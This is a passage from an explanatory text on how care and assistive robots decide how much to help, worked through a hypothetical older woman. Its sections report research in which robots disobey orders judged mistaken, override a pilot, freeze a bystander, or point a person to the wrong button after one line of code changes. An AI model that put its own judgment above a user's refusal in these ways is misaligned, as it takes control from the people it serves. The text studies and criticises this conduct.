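Someone who steers a robotic arm with a joystick has a different problem. The arm can move in more directions than the joystick can, and small errors add up. Shared control combines the person's command with one that the robot computes:

*u* = (1 − α) · *u*<sub>person</sub> + α · *u*<sub>robot</sub>

The value α sets the robot's share of control, from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Suppose someone pushes the joystick straight ahead while the robot computes that the cup is 40 degrees to the left. With α at 0.5 and both commands equally strong, the arm moves 20 degrees to the left. Many systems raise α as their estimate of what the person is reaching for becomes more certain, so the amount of help depends on a guess about the person's goal.

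Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robotic arm to objects on a table at different settings of α. The joystick always controlled the speed, so only the direction was shared. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths, but participants felt less like they were the ones moving it. At some high settings, though, the paths were almost the shortest and participants still rated their sense of agency above neutral. They could usually tell two settings apart when α differed by 0.2 but not by 0.1, so a robot could raise its share in small steps without the user noticing any single step.

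In a second part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near the dial's starting position of 0.5 in just over half of the 192 trials, and in two thirds of the trials the setting did not change during the task. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position may have biased people, and suspect that using the dial took too much attention. Users who are given a control may not use it, and may end up with the designer's default. Most participants were under 31, and the researchers caution against applying the results directly to disabled people.

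The researchers also propose that a robot monitor the loss of agency as it happens by measuring the angle between the direction the person commanded and the direction the arm took. In the cup example, the angle is 20 degrees. People had a weaker sense of agency when the angle was larger. The measure is promising, but it relies on the joystick command matching what the person meant. For someone with a tremor, a large correction might bring the arm closer to what they intended.

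How much control people feel they have also depends on who set the robot up. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people and asked how much in control they would feel with each. Their statistical model estimated ratings, on a five-point scale, of 3.4 for a robot that users steer themselves, 2.5 for one that works alone after users have taught it, and 1.5 for one that works alone using the manufacturer's program. A robot steered remotely by a professional scored about as low as the manufacturer-programmed one, unless the user trusted the professional. The second and third robots both work alone, so the difference in their ratings comes from who decided what they should do.

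Preferences also varied with the stakes. People mostly favoured the two robots that work alone for watering plants and fetching the mail, but overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves for fetching prescribed medicine after surgery or making a snack for a child with allergies. All the participants were between 18 and 34 and were imagining robots they had not used. Someone with Mrs Brandt's weak grip might find steering a robot to the medicine cabinet more tiring than walking there.

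### Feeling in control of a meal

Feeding is a better test, because the person cannot do the task alone and the robot puts a spoon in their mouth. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), by Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, compared levels of robot autonomy in feeding people with mobility impairments. According to Collier and colleagues, participants tended to prefer the versions that took more effort but gave them more control. Collier's paper also describes a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries either steered a robotic arm by hand or let it work alone. The autonomous arm took much less effort to use, but those who steered by hand were more satisfied on average.

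Designers may be able to help people feel in control without giving them more buttons to press. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from users of two feeding robots that adjust to the person without any command. One uses sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing and talking, and holds the spoon back until the person is ready. The other monitors the face and head for signs of discomfort and changes how fast the spoon moves and how close it comes. Of the comments that touched on responsiveness, 11 of 15 about the first robot and 13 of 15 about the second described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to the user.

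When the glasses failed to detect that someone was still chewing, that person had to watch the robot more closely, which cancelled some of the benefit. Only 2 of the 43 participants in the two studies had motor impairments, and some of the researchers had helped to build the robots. A robot that times each spoonful well may also make someone feel in control even if they have no way of refusing the next one. Anyone who tunes α, or the timing of a spoonful, to maximise the feeling of control should make sure that the person can also stop the robot.

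### The smallest hint that works

A robot that only talks can still adjust how much it helps. In graded prompting, which teachers and therapists also use, the helper starts with the weakest hint and gives a stronger one only if that doesn't work. To help someone button a shirt, the robot might first wait, then ask how the shirt is going, then point out which button comes next, then explain where to put each thumb. The designer has to choose how long the robot waits between hints and which hint it starts with the next day. Starting one level below the hint that worked yesterday reduces help over time, as a decay factor does.

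A robot could avoid these choices by waiting for a request, but people are slow to ask. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025), 20 adults assembled a 32-piece puzzle with an industrial robot arm, and the researchers hid one of the pieces. A human assistant outside the room would help anyone who said "need help". Participants took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask after realising they needed help, and two never asked. Eleven of the 20 were open to help from a robot, but only six were open to help from a person. Some worried about bothering the helper or being judged.

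The researchers graded the need for help from video. At the lowest level, participants paused or looked around. At the next, they searched the instructions, and at the highest, they asked for help. Participants spent about 28% of the task at one of these levels, mostly the lowest. These signs would give a robot plenty of early warning, but a pause can also mean that someone is thinking. Two investigators watching recordings can tell the difference more easily than a robot in a bedroom. The participants were also healthy adults doing a puzzle. Someone with memory loss may stop because she has forgotten what she was doing, and then a prompt after ten seconds may be kinder than one after two minutes.

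Robots that coach people through exercises without touching them have had little clinical testing. When Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer reviewed the field in 2009, they found reports that patients cooperated and were satisfied, and asked whether the coach needed to be a physical robot. Patients' satisfaction doesn't show that they got the smallest hints that would have worked.

### Choosing the numbers for a shirt

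The assist-as-needed rule can work for Mrs Brandt's buttons with few changes. The help level could run from 0 to 4, where 0 means waiting, 1 giving a spoken tip, 2 holding the cloth steady, 3 starting the button through its hole, and 4 fastening it. The error could be the number of minutes beyond one that she spent on the last button, with *f* set to 0.5 and *g* to 1. The robot would round the result down.

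| Button | Help level used | Time taken | Error | Next help level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 (wait) | 3 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 (hold the cloth) | 1 minute | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 (spoken tip) | 1 minute | 0 | 0.5, so wait |
| Fourth | 0 (wait) | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 | 1.75, so a spoken tip |

The robot sensibly steps in when she is stuck, backs off when she manages, and does not start helping with every button because she struggled with one. A robot with *f* at 1 would still be holding the cloth for the third button. If it also carried its level of help over from day to day, one bad Monday could determine how much it helped her for the rest of the week.

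But every number in the table depends on a choice made outside the rule. The one-minute limit treats slowness as failure, which is reasonable if a taxi is waiting but insulting if she likes to take her time. Counting failed attempts instead would let her be slow, and measuring frustration would let her fail repeatedly, as long as she didn't get frustrated. A high *f* spares her effort, while a low one makes her practise. The rule also doesn't establish whether she just wants the shirt buttoned or wants to button it herself.

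An engineer who picks these values is deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much the user's time, comfort and independence count against one another. Once somebody has made that decision, feedback control is a good way to carry it out, and better than a fixed level of help because it adjusts to how she is doing from one button to the next. She should have a large part in the decision, ideally with a therapist who knows how much practice could improve her grip. Yang and colleagues' results suggest she would also feel more in control of a robot she had helped to set up.

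The refused pill shows what can go wrong if nobody thinks about the goal. Suppose a programmer counts an untaken pill as an error of 1 and uses the rule to set the strength of the reminders, with *f* at 0.8 and *g* at 1. Each time Mrs Brandt says no, the reminders get stronger, from 1 to 1.8 to 2.44 and on towards 5. The controller is working correctly, but the programmer has defined her refusal as an error to be corrected.

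## Choosing the action with the best predicted outcome for the person

A feedback controller reacts to an error that has already happened. A robot that can predict outcomes can compare its options before it touches anything. It lists the actions it could take, estimates how likely each outcome is, scores how good each outcome would be, and calculates:

value of an action = sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability × score)

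It then takes the action with the highest value. If Mrs Brandt's pill reminders had worked this way, the programmer could have given her annoyance a negative score, which would have counted against each further reminder.

This approach rests on consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends only on its consequences. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Alan Winfield argues that this is a practical place to start because a robot can estimate consequences by running a simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that has duties or virtues. The hard part is choosing how to score outcomes, because the robot ignores anything the score leaves out.

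### Pleasure and health

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built Jeremy, a program named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It gives advice but does not act. As Misselhorn describes it, the user lists the possible actions and the people each would affect. For each person, the user enters a score from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant) and a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Jeremy multiplies the two, adds up the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

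Suppose the nurse asks Jeremy whether to press Mrs Brandt about the pill. She expects that pressing would annoy Mrs Brandt (−1 with probability 0.8) and relieve the nurse (+1 with probability 0.8), which adds up to 0. Leaving Mrs Brandt alone would please Mrs Brandt (+1 with probability 0.8) and might worry the nurse (−1 with probability 0.5), which adds up to 0.3, so Jeremy recommends leaving her alone. If the nurse had put the probability of annoyance at 0.2, pressing would have scored 0.6 and Jeremy would have recommended it.

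Misselhorn warns that people readily underestimate the harm to others when they expect to benefit themselves. Jeremy's arithmetic is impartial, but the estimates it uses may be biased. The Andersons themselves came to doubt utilitarianism, partly because they worried about fairness, and turned to duties that do not reduce to a single sum of pleasure.

One way to limit the bias is to score outcomes only for the person receiving care, using instruments instead of opinions. In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) sketched such a household robot but did not build or test it. One part of its software estimates the user's health from a wearable sensor, a medical questionnaire and visible symptoms. Another maps hazards in the home. A third combines this information with the tasks the robot could do and scores each outcome, and a planner then finds the best sequence of actions.

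The scale runs from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. A body temperature of 104°F (40°C) might score −800, and 108°F (42°C) scores −1000. The robot would mop the kitchen when the user was least likely to walk through it, because a wet floor makes a fall more likely. If it was unsure, it could ask whether she expected to go there in the next 20 minutes.

A standard objection to utilitarian machines is that nobody can calculate every consequence for everyone, for all time. Cloos replies that utilitarianism defines what makes an action right but doesn't have to be used as a method for making decisions. A robot can aim at well-being and still choose using estimates from limited information. This is a fair answer, but it makes the robot's choices depend heavily on those estimates. In Cloos's design, for instance, the robot gives aspirin to someone it estimates is having a stroke.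 Some strokes are bleeds, which aspirin can make worse, so doctors normally scan the brain first.

Vital signs are also a poor guide to how much help to give Mrs Brandt in the morning. Her blood pressure will be much the same whether she or the robot buttons the shirt. If struggling raises her pulse, taking over may even score higher. The robot would also have a reason to keep pressing her to take the pill for as long as it predicted that the drug would improve her readings, because her refusal has no score of its own. Misselhorn adds that constant monitoring threatens the privacy people need to run their own lives.

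Neither system would be likely to detect a skill lost over months. Mrs Brandt could forget how to do up a button and still have an ideal blood pressure of 120/80. Jeremy could count the loss only if the user thought of it and entered it as future displeasure. Cloos planned later versions that would measure pleasure and pain, and then something closer to happiness. These might detect her frustration at losing the skill, but not if she had come to enjoy being dressed.

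### Keeping people out of danger

Winfield's own robot scores physical danger. It has a simulator, which he calls a consequence engine, that predicts where the robot and anyone nearby will end up after each possible next action. He explains on Robohub that the engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and only blocks bad actions.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, illustrate the scoring with a robot and a person both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

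| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person first |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. In this case, it moves ahead and to the right, accepting a collision.

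Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 centimetres across. A second robot, which could not detect the hole, stood in for the human. Every half second, the first robot's engine simulated the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible actions. The first robot intercepted the "human" in every run by driving close enough to trigger its collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole.

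The researchers then added a second "human" for the robot to save. *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) reports that in 33 runs the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it had time to save one. When it saved neither, it had started towards one, detected the danger to the other, and kept changing course until it was too late for either.

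Winfield had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing between them, partly because he thought ethicists should write that rule. Sharkey points out that the programmers had set the robot's preferences, so the hesitation also came from its programming. Choosing at random and sticking with the choice would probably have prevented much of the dithering, without settling whose life mattered more. A dressing robot that reconsidered twice a second could similarly reach for a button, draw back when Mrs Brandt moved, and then reach again.

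The danger scores also depend on the person. A low-speed collision may deserve a 4 for a healthy adult, but it could break an 82-year-old's hip.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, which searches through a program's possible states, to confirm that a model of the engine selects actions that keep people safe when it can. But they assume that someone else has already set the priorities, and they say that ranking people first and outcomes second is too simple for many cases, such as when a home robot has to weigh privacy against reporting a problem.

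### One line of code

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed this with two humanoid robots, each about 60 centimetres tall. One played a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other played the human's assistant and had the answer. The assistant could walk to either button, point to either button, or do nothing.

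The assistant scored each action by how far it expected each player to end up from the wrong button. The researchers' formula gives a score of about 0.08 to a player standing on the wrong button and about 0.92 to a player half a metre away from it. The human's score is written *q*<sub>h</sub> and the assistant's is *q*<sub>a</sub>. The researchers produced three kinds of behaviour by changing one line of code.

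- When the assistant maximised *q*<sub>h</sub>, it pointed to the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone.
- When it maximised *q*<sub>a</sub>, it went to the correct button itself, whatever the human was doing.
- When it maximised −*q*<sub>h</sub>, it pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one.

The assistant intervened only if its best and worst options differed by more than 0.2, a threshold that the researchers had chosen.

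In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that he now had serious doubts about building ethical decisions into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. He worried that a manufacturer might exploit vulnerable users, that someone might choose bad settings, and that hackers might change the robot's rules. To guard against bad settings, he suggested that robots should have no ethics settings that users can adjust.

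This would protect Mrs Brandt from a meddling relative, but it would also stop her from choosing how much help she wants. A designer could compromise by locking the code that makes her welfare count in favour of an action, while letting her set how strongly the robot avoids unwanted help.

### Which harms are the robot's business

A robot that scores danger needs a limit on which dangers it should act on. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, call this limit the robot's "sphere of responsibility". An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs cannot be responsible for preventing a fall on the second floor, but it may still be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can hear that someone has fallen there. They use "responsible" only to mark which harms the robot must deal with, not to suggest blaming it.

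Hutler and colleagues also distinguish causing harm from allowing it, which Winfield's scoring does not. In the hole example, the person gets a 10 whether the robot pushes her in or stands still. Hutler and colleagues give more weight to not causing harm, but they note that starting a task can change what counts as causing it. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has caused the infection that follows. A robot that pulls one sleeve onto Mrs Brandt and then stops leaves her worse off than if it had never started.

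Hutler and colleagues propose helping robots recognise harms with a catalogue that links features of objects to the vulnerabilities of particular people. A rug, for example, is more dangerous to someone who shuffles. The catalogue would include emotional harm and loss of dignity as well as injury. However, a robot perhaps shouldn't prevent harms that a competent adult chooses to risk. It might then have to accept some refusals of medicine, but it would need to know whether the person was competent. Hutler and colleagues doubt that we should want robots to judge a patient's autonomy at all, and would have them hand decisions beyond their abilities to a trained person.

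Designers could add lost skill to the catalogue of harms, but Winfield's engine would not detect it because it simulates only 10 seconds ahead. His simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so simulating 90 days would take 3.6 hours for each option. A bigger obstacle than computing time is that the simulator models where bodies move, but not how a person's dexterity or confidence changes when somebody else fastens their buttons.

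### Learning what the person wants

In an assistance game, the robot scores outcomes by the person's own preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the usual form of the game. A person and a robot take turns acting and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity, θ, that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them as it watches her act.

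For the shirt, θ could have just two values: "wants help" and "wants to do it herself". Suppose the robot begins with a probability of 0.5 for each. Mrs Brandt then stops for half a minute. From past mornings, the robot estimates that she pauses this long 60% of the time when she wants help and 20% of the time when she doesn't. The probability that she wants help is now:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

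The pause is evidence that she wants help only because she pauses more often when she does. If she rested between buttons every morning, the robot could learn nothing from it. The meaning of a pause therefore depends on how she behaves in general, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* treats this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games. People can also change how they signal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated encounters in which both the human and the assistant learn, and gives efficient methods for both to reach near-optimal behaviour.

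To choose an action, the robot needs a measure of how bad a mistake would be as well as the probability of 0.75.

### Waiting, asking or acting

Suppose that help Mrs Brandt wants is worth 1, help she doesn't want is worth −2, and waiting is worth 0. Asking her costs 0.2, because it interrupts her, and for now she always answers truthfully. If *p* is the probability that she wants help, the three options are worth:

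- wait: 0
- ask: *p* × 1 − 0.2 = *p* − 0.2
- act: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2

Asking is better than waiting when *p* is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 3*p* − 2 is greater than *p* − 0.2, which happens when *p* is above 0.9. The robot should therefore wait when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and act when it is above 0.9. At 0.75, asking is worth 0.55 and acting is worth 0.25, so the robot should ask.

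If unwanted help is worth −*L* and asking reduces the value of the outcome by *c*, the robot should act when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*. The lower threshold is *c*, which does not depend on *L*. The table uses *c* = 0.2.

| Value of unwanted help | Wait below | Act without asking above | Act above, if it could not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
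| −4 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| −10 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

If the value of unwanted help is between −0.25 and 0, say −0.1, asking is never the best option, so the robot should go straight from waiting to acting. This seems right for switching on a light as she enters a dark room.

The calculation also has a less welcome result. The more the robot's questions annoy Mrs Brandt, the less certain it needs to be before touching her shirt without permission. If she has already answered four questions this morning, a fifth might carry a penalty of 0.5. The robot should then wait if its confidence is below 0.5, but act without asking if its confidence is above 0.75.

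Her answers may be unreliable too. Suppose that when she doesn't want help, she says yes a quarter of the time to be polite. With the original penalty of 0.2 for asking, asking is now worth 1.5*p* − 0.7. It is the best option only when *p* is between about 0.47 and 0.87, a narrower range than when the robot treats her yes as reliable.

No finite penalty can give her a veto either. If unwanted help were worth −100, the robot would still act without asking once *p* was above 0.998. That may not matter for buttons, but nobody should put a pill in her mouth based on a probability. A designer who wants her refusal to be final needs a rule that removes an action she has refused from the list before the robot compares scores.

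### When the robot should disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, ask what a preference-learning robot should do with a direct order. In their model, the human orders an action and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The robot treats the order as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she is "noisily rational", which means that she is more likely to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

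probability of ordering action *a* ∝ exp(*Q*(*a*; θ) / β)

*Q* measures how good the action is for someone with preferences θ, and β measures how error-prone she is. She almost always orders the best action when β is close to 0, and her orders are random when it is very large.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of the human can expect to do at least as well as one that always obeys. The best possible robot would obey every order only if the human were perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run this advantage is larger with people who make more mistakes. The robot also learns more slowly from these people, because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the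 human.

This theorem is uncomfortable in Mrs Brandt's case, since a robot that set β higher because of her memory loss would have more reason to overrule her than to overrule her neighbour. Ghosh and colleagues objected to much the same inference when they criticised helpers who dismiss disabled people's decisions.

In this model, the reward depends on the situation, the robot's action and her preferences, but not on what she ordered. Buttoning the shirt is therefore worth the same whether she asked for it or forbade it. If being overruled is bad in itself, the theorem leaves out that harm. A designer could add a penalty for it, which would make disobedience rarer.

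Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience, because a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys too little and may do worse than one that always obeys, whereas if the model includes extra things the person doesn't care about, the robot obeys more and still does better than one that always obeys. Suppose the model covers only speed and comfort. When Mrs Brandt says "leave it", neither explains her order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. If the model also includes pride in dressing herself, the robot can make sense of the order and follow it.

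They also suggest a way to detect the problem. A robot that picks whichever preferences best explain her orders should nearly always obey her first one, because some set of preferences will usually make that order reasonable. If the robot is about to disobey a first order, its model is probably missing something, and it should go back to obeying. This is a sensible safeguard for a robot that is new to someone's home.

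*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that assistance games assume the person has a fixed set of preferences for the robot to discover. The games allow for the robot being unsure what those preferences are, but not for the person having no settled preferences. The paper also objects to treating facts about how people behave as instructions for how a machine ought to behave. Asking the person is better than inferring everything from what she does, but she may not have made up her mind about the buttons until the robot asks.

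The objection matters most when the person is losing a skill, because the robot's own help may have caused the wish for help that it detects. An assistance game could in principle give weight to keeping her skill, if θ included that preference and the robot looked far enough ahead. But these games usually discount future rewards. At a discount of 5% a day, a loss 90 days away counts about 1% as much as the same loss today.

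### Keeping the person's options open

A robot could also help without working out what the person wants, by increasing what she is able to bring about. Researchers measure this with empowerment, a quantity from information theory. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define a person's empowerment in a situation *s* as:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*<sub>T</sub> | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S*<sub>T</sub> | *s*) = *H*(*S*<sub>T</sub> | *s*) − *H*(*S*<sub>T</sub> | *A*, *s*)

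*A* is a sequence of *T* actions by the person, and *S*<sub>T</sub> is the state of the world after them. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *I*, the mutual information, is how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

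Suppose a laundry basket blocks the hall, and Mrs Brandt can reach four places: her bed, her chair, the window and the bathroom. Her empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. If the robot moves the basket, she can also reach the kitchen, the living room, the front door and the garden. That makes eight places, or 3 bits. But if the robot carries her to the kitchen whatever she does, only one outcome is possible and her empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 1, or 0. Clearing her path therefore gives her more empowerment than carrying her, which makes empowerment attractive as a guide to how much help to give.

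Du and colleagues first tested the empowerment assistant in a simulated grid, where it could move blocks that trapped a simulated person. They compared it with an assistant that tried to infer the person's goal. With the person trapped in the centre of the grid, goal inference succeeded every time when it considered only two possible goals and one was correct. It succeeded in 55% of trials when the true goal was not among those it considered, and in 50% when it considered every square. Sometimes it put a block on top of the goal. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time without knowing the goal, though the person took more steps on average (4.8, against 2.6 for goal inference at its best).

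The researchers then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with help from a software copilot. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute, so the copilot used a rough substitute, the spread of positions the craft could end up in. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the substitute measure. Participants found the task easier with the first copilot and on average felt more in control, but the difference in control was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked.

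The copilot's training reward combined successful landings with a small bonus for empowerment. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because hovering kept more options open than landing. A care robot with the same fault might never get Mrs Brandt dressed, since putting on one shirt would rule out the others.

Ellis, Myers and Tuyls (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained coding assistants to step back when the user had an important decision to make. The assistants raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a baseline.

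A count of reachable states is a limited measure of what matters to someone because it gives the garden and the laundry cupboard equal weight. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds that the classic measure ignores people's limited rationality. Mrs Brandt may be physically able to reach the front door but forget on the way why she wanted to go there.

Anyone using the measure must also decide whose options count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that served one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. They generated 400 small grids and, looking three steps ahead, counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

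| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximised user's empowerment | Assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some grids, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In others, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't benefit the user. The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander, possibly because it treated their movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do so, since its predictions already accounted for the bystander's movements.

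When the researchers had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the user-only version had reduced it. In the rest it made no significant difference, and the user achieved less. These are simulations on five-by-five grids, so the percentages are weak evidence about real homes, but the same conflict could arise in a care home, where a robot waiting in a narrow corridor to help one resident could block another resident's walker.

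### Putting a price on lost skill

When Mrs Brandt loses a skill, her empowerment falls only if the robot calculates what she could do without its help. Suppose that in January she can put on any of her four outfits, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. By April, after months of help, she can manage only two by herself, though she can still wear any of the four by asking the robot. Her empowerment is still 2 bits if the robot includes its own help in the calculation, and 1 bit if it doesn't.

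The robot must also update its estimate of what Mrs Brandt can do. Du and colleagues' grid assistant assumed that the person could move to any free neighbouring square, so it would have kept counting abilities that the person had lost. To detect such a loss, Mrs Brandt's robot would have to compare her unaided empowerment from month to month, using mornings when it had not helped her.

Detecting a loss is easier than preventing one, which requires predicting how help now will affect later ability. The wait, ask or act calculation can include this effect. Suppose each button the robot fastens reduces Mrs Brandt's future skill by 0.3, whether or not she wanted the help. Asking is then worth 0.7*p* − 0.2, and acting is worth 3*p* − 2.3. The robot should wait when *p* is below about 0.29, instead of 0.2, and act without asking when *p* is above about 0.91.

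With a penalty of 0.8, the robot would never ask, and it would wait even if it were 90% sure that she wanted help. Unless she had agreed to this, it would be paternalism in Ghosh and colleagues' sense.

Other researchers have started to treat a person's learning as the goal. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for chatbots, connects learning with empowerment and scores an assistant highly for guiding a student without giving away the answer. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also targets human skill. But unlike a student, who has usually come to learn, Mrs Brandt may just want to be dressed before breakfast.

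The 0.3 figure for lost ability is invented, and no study described so far measures the real loss. Even Avorn and Langer's puzzle trial doesn't show how much ability a woman with a weak grip loses when someone fastens one button for her.

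## Weighing duties learned from ethicists' verdicts

A designer who wants a robot to weigh Mrs Brandt's future skill against a buttoned shirt has to put a number on each, but has no obvious source for the numbers. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who had built Jeremy with Chris Armen, tried to avoid this problem by asking ethicists what someone should do in particular cases, which is easier to answer than how much a duty weighs. They then had a computer search for a rule that fitted the verdicts.

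Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm, any of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross advises using intuition when duties conflict. Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. To address this, they adopt the philosopher John Rawls's method of going back and forth between verdicts on cases and general principles, correcting each in the light of the other.

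### Four patients who say no

The program MedEthEx advises on one dilemma. When a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, the worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal.

The program describes each action by three scores, for non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. A score of −2 means the action seriously violates the duty, and +2 means it satisfies the duty as fully as possible. On autonomy, trying again scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. To be fully autonomous, a decision must rest on a sufficient understanding of the situation and be free enough of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain, the effects of drugs or irrational fears. If Mrs Brandt refuses her pill because she wrongly believes she took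 it at breakfast, accepting her refusal scores +1.

One of the training cases is a patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and will probably die without it. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores (2, 2, −1), and accepting the refusal scores (−2, −2, 2). The ethicists judged that accepting is right. MedEthEx subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one, which gives (−4, −4, 3). The right action therefore does worse on the first two duties and better on the third.

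| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug that eases a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
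| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The virus case shows how much the available options matter. The ethicists accept the patient's refusal, even though it is based on a false rumour, because the drug would do little good. But a doctor could also tell the patient that the rumour is false and leave the decision to him. MedEthEx does not include this option, although it would be the natural one for Mrs Brandt, who may only need to hear that the pill is still in its box.

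### How the program finds a rule

The Andersons use inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit labelled examples. Each right verdict also supplies a wrong one, because swapping the two actions reverses the signs. The learned rule must cover every right verdict and no wrong one.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe the search step by step. A rule has one or more clauses, each setting a lower bound for the difference on each duty. The virus and surgery cases are enough to illustrate it. The difference on non-maleficence is 0 in both, so only beneficence and autonomy matter. The differences on those two duties are (−2, 2) and (4, −2) for the right verdicts, and (2, −2) and (−4, 2) for the wrong ones.

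1. The program starts with every lower bound at its minimum, −4, so the rule covers all four verdicts.
2. It raises the bound for autonomy to −1, which excludes the wrong verdict (2, −2).
3. It raises the bound for beneficence to −3, which excludes the wrong verdict (−4, 2).
4. The clause still covers the right verdict on the virus, but it has lost the right verdict on surgery. The program therefore adds a new clause with its bounds at the minimum and raises the bound for beneficence to 3. This clause covers the surgery verdict and neither of the wrong ones.

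With all four patients, MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if any of these clauses is true:

- autonomy favours it by at least 3;
- non-maleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- non-maleficence favours it by at least 1, and autonomy is at least −2;
- beneficence favours it by at least 3, and autonomy is at least −2.

Anderson and colleagues' result is that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. The worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal even if the patient will die, because accepting it always gains 3 on autonomy.

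The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, and the rule learned from four of them gave the right answer in the other 14. But the verdicts came from a book by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The score for autonomy also has a separate level for fully autonomous decisions, so a person had drawn the most important distinction before the program began to learn. MedEthEx is better at turning scattered verdicts into a short rule that others can inspect than at discovering anything the ethicists did not already believe.

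### Why the duties have no fixed weights

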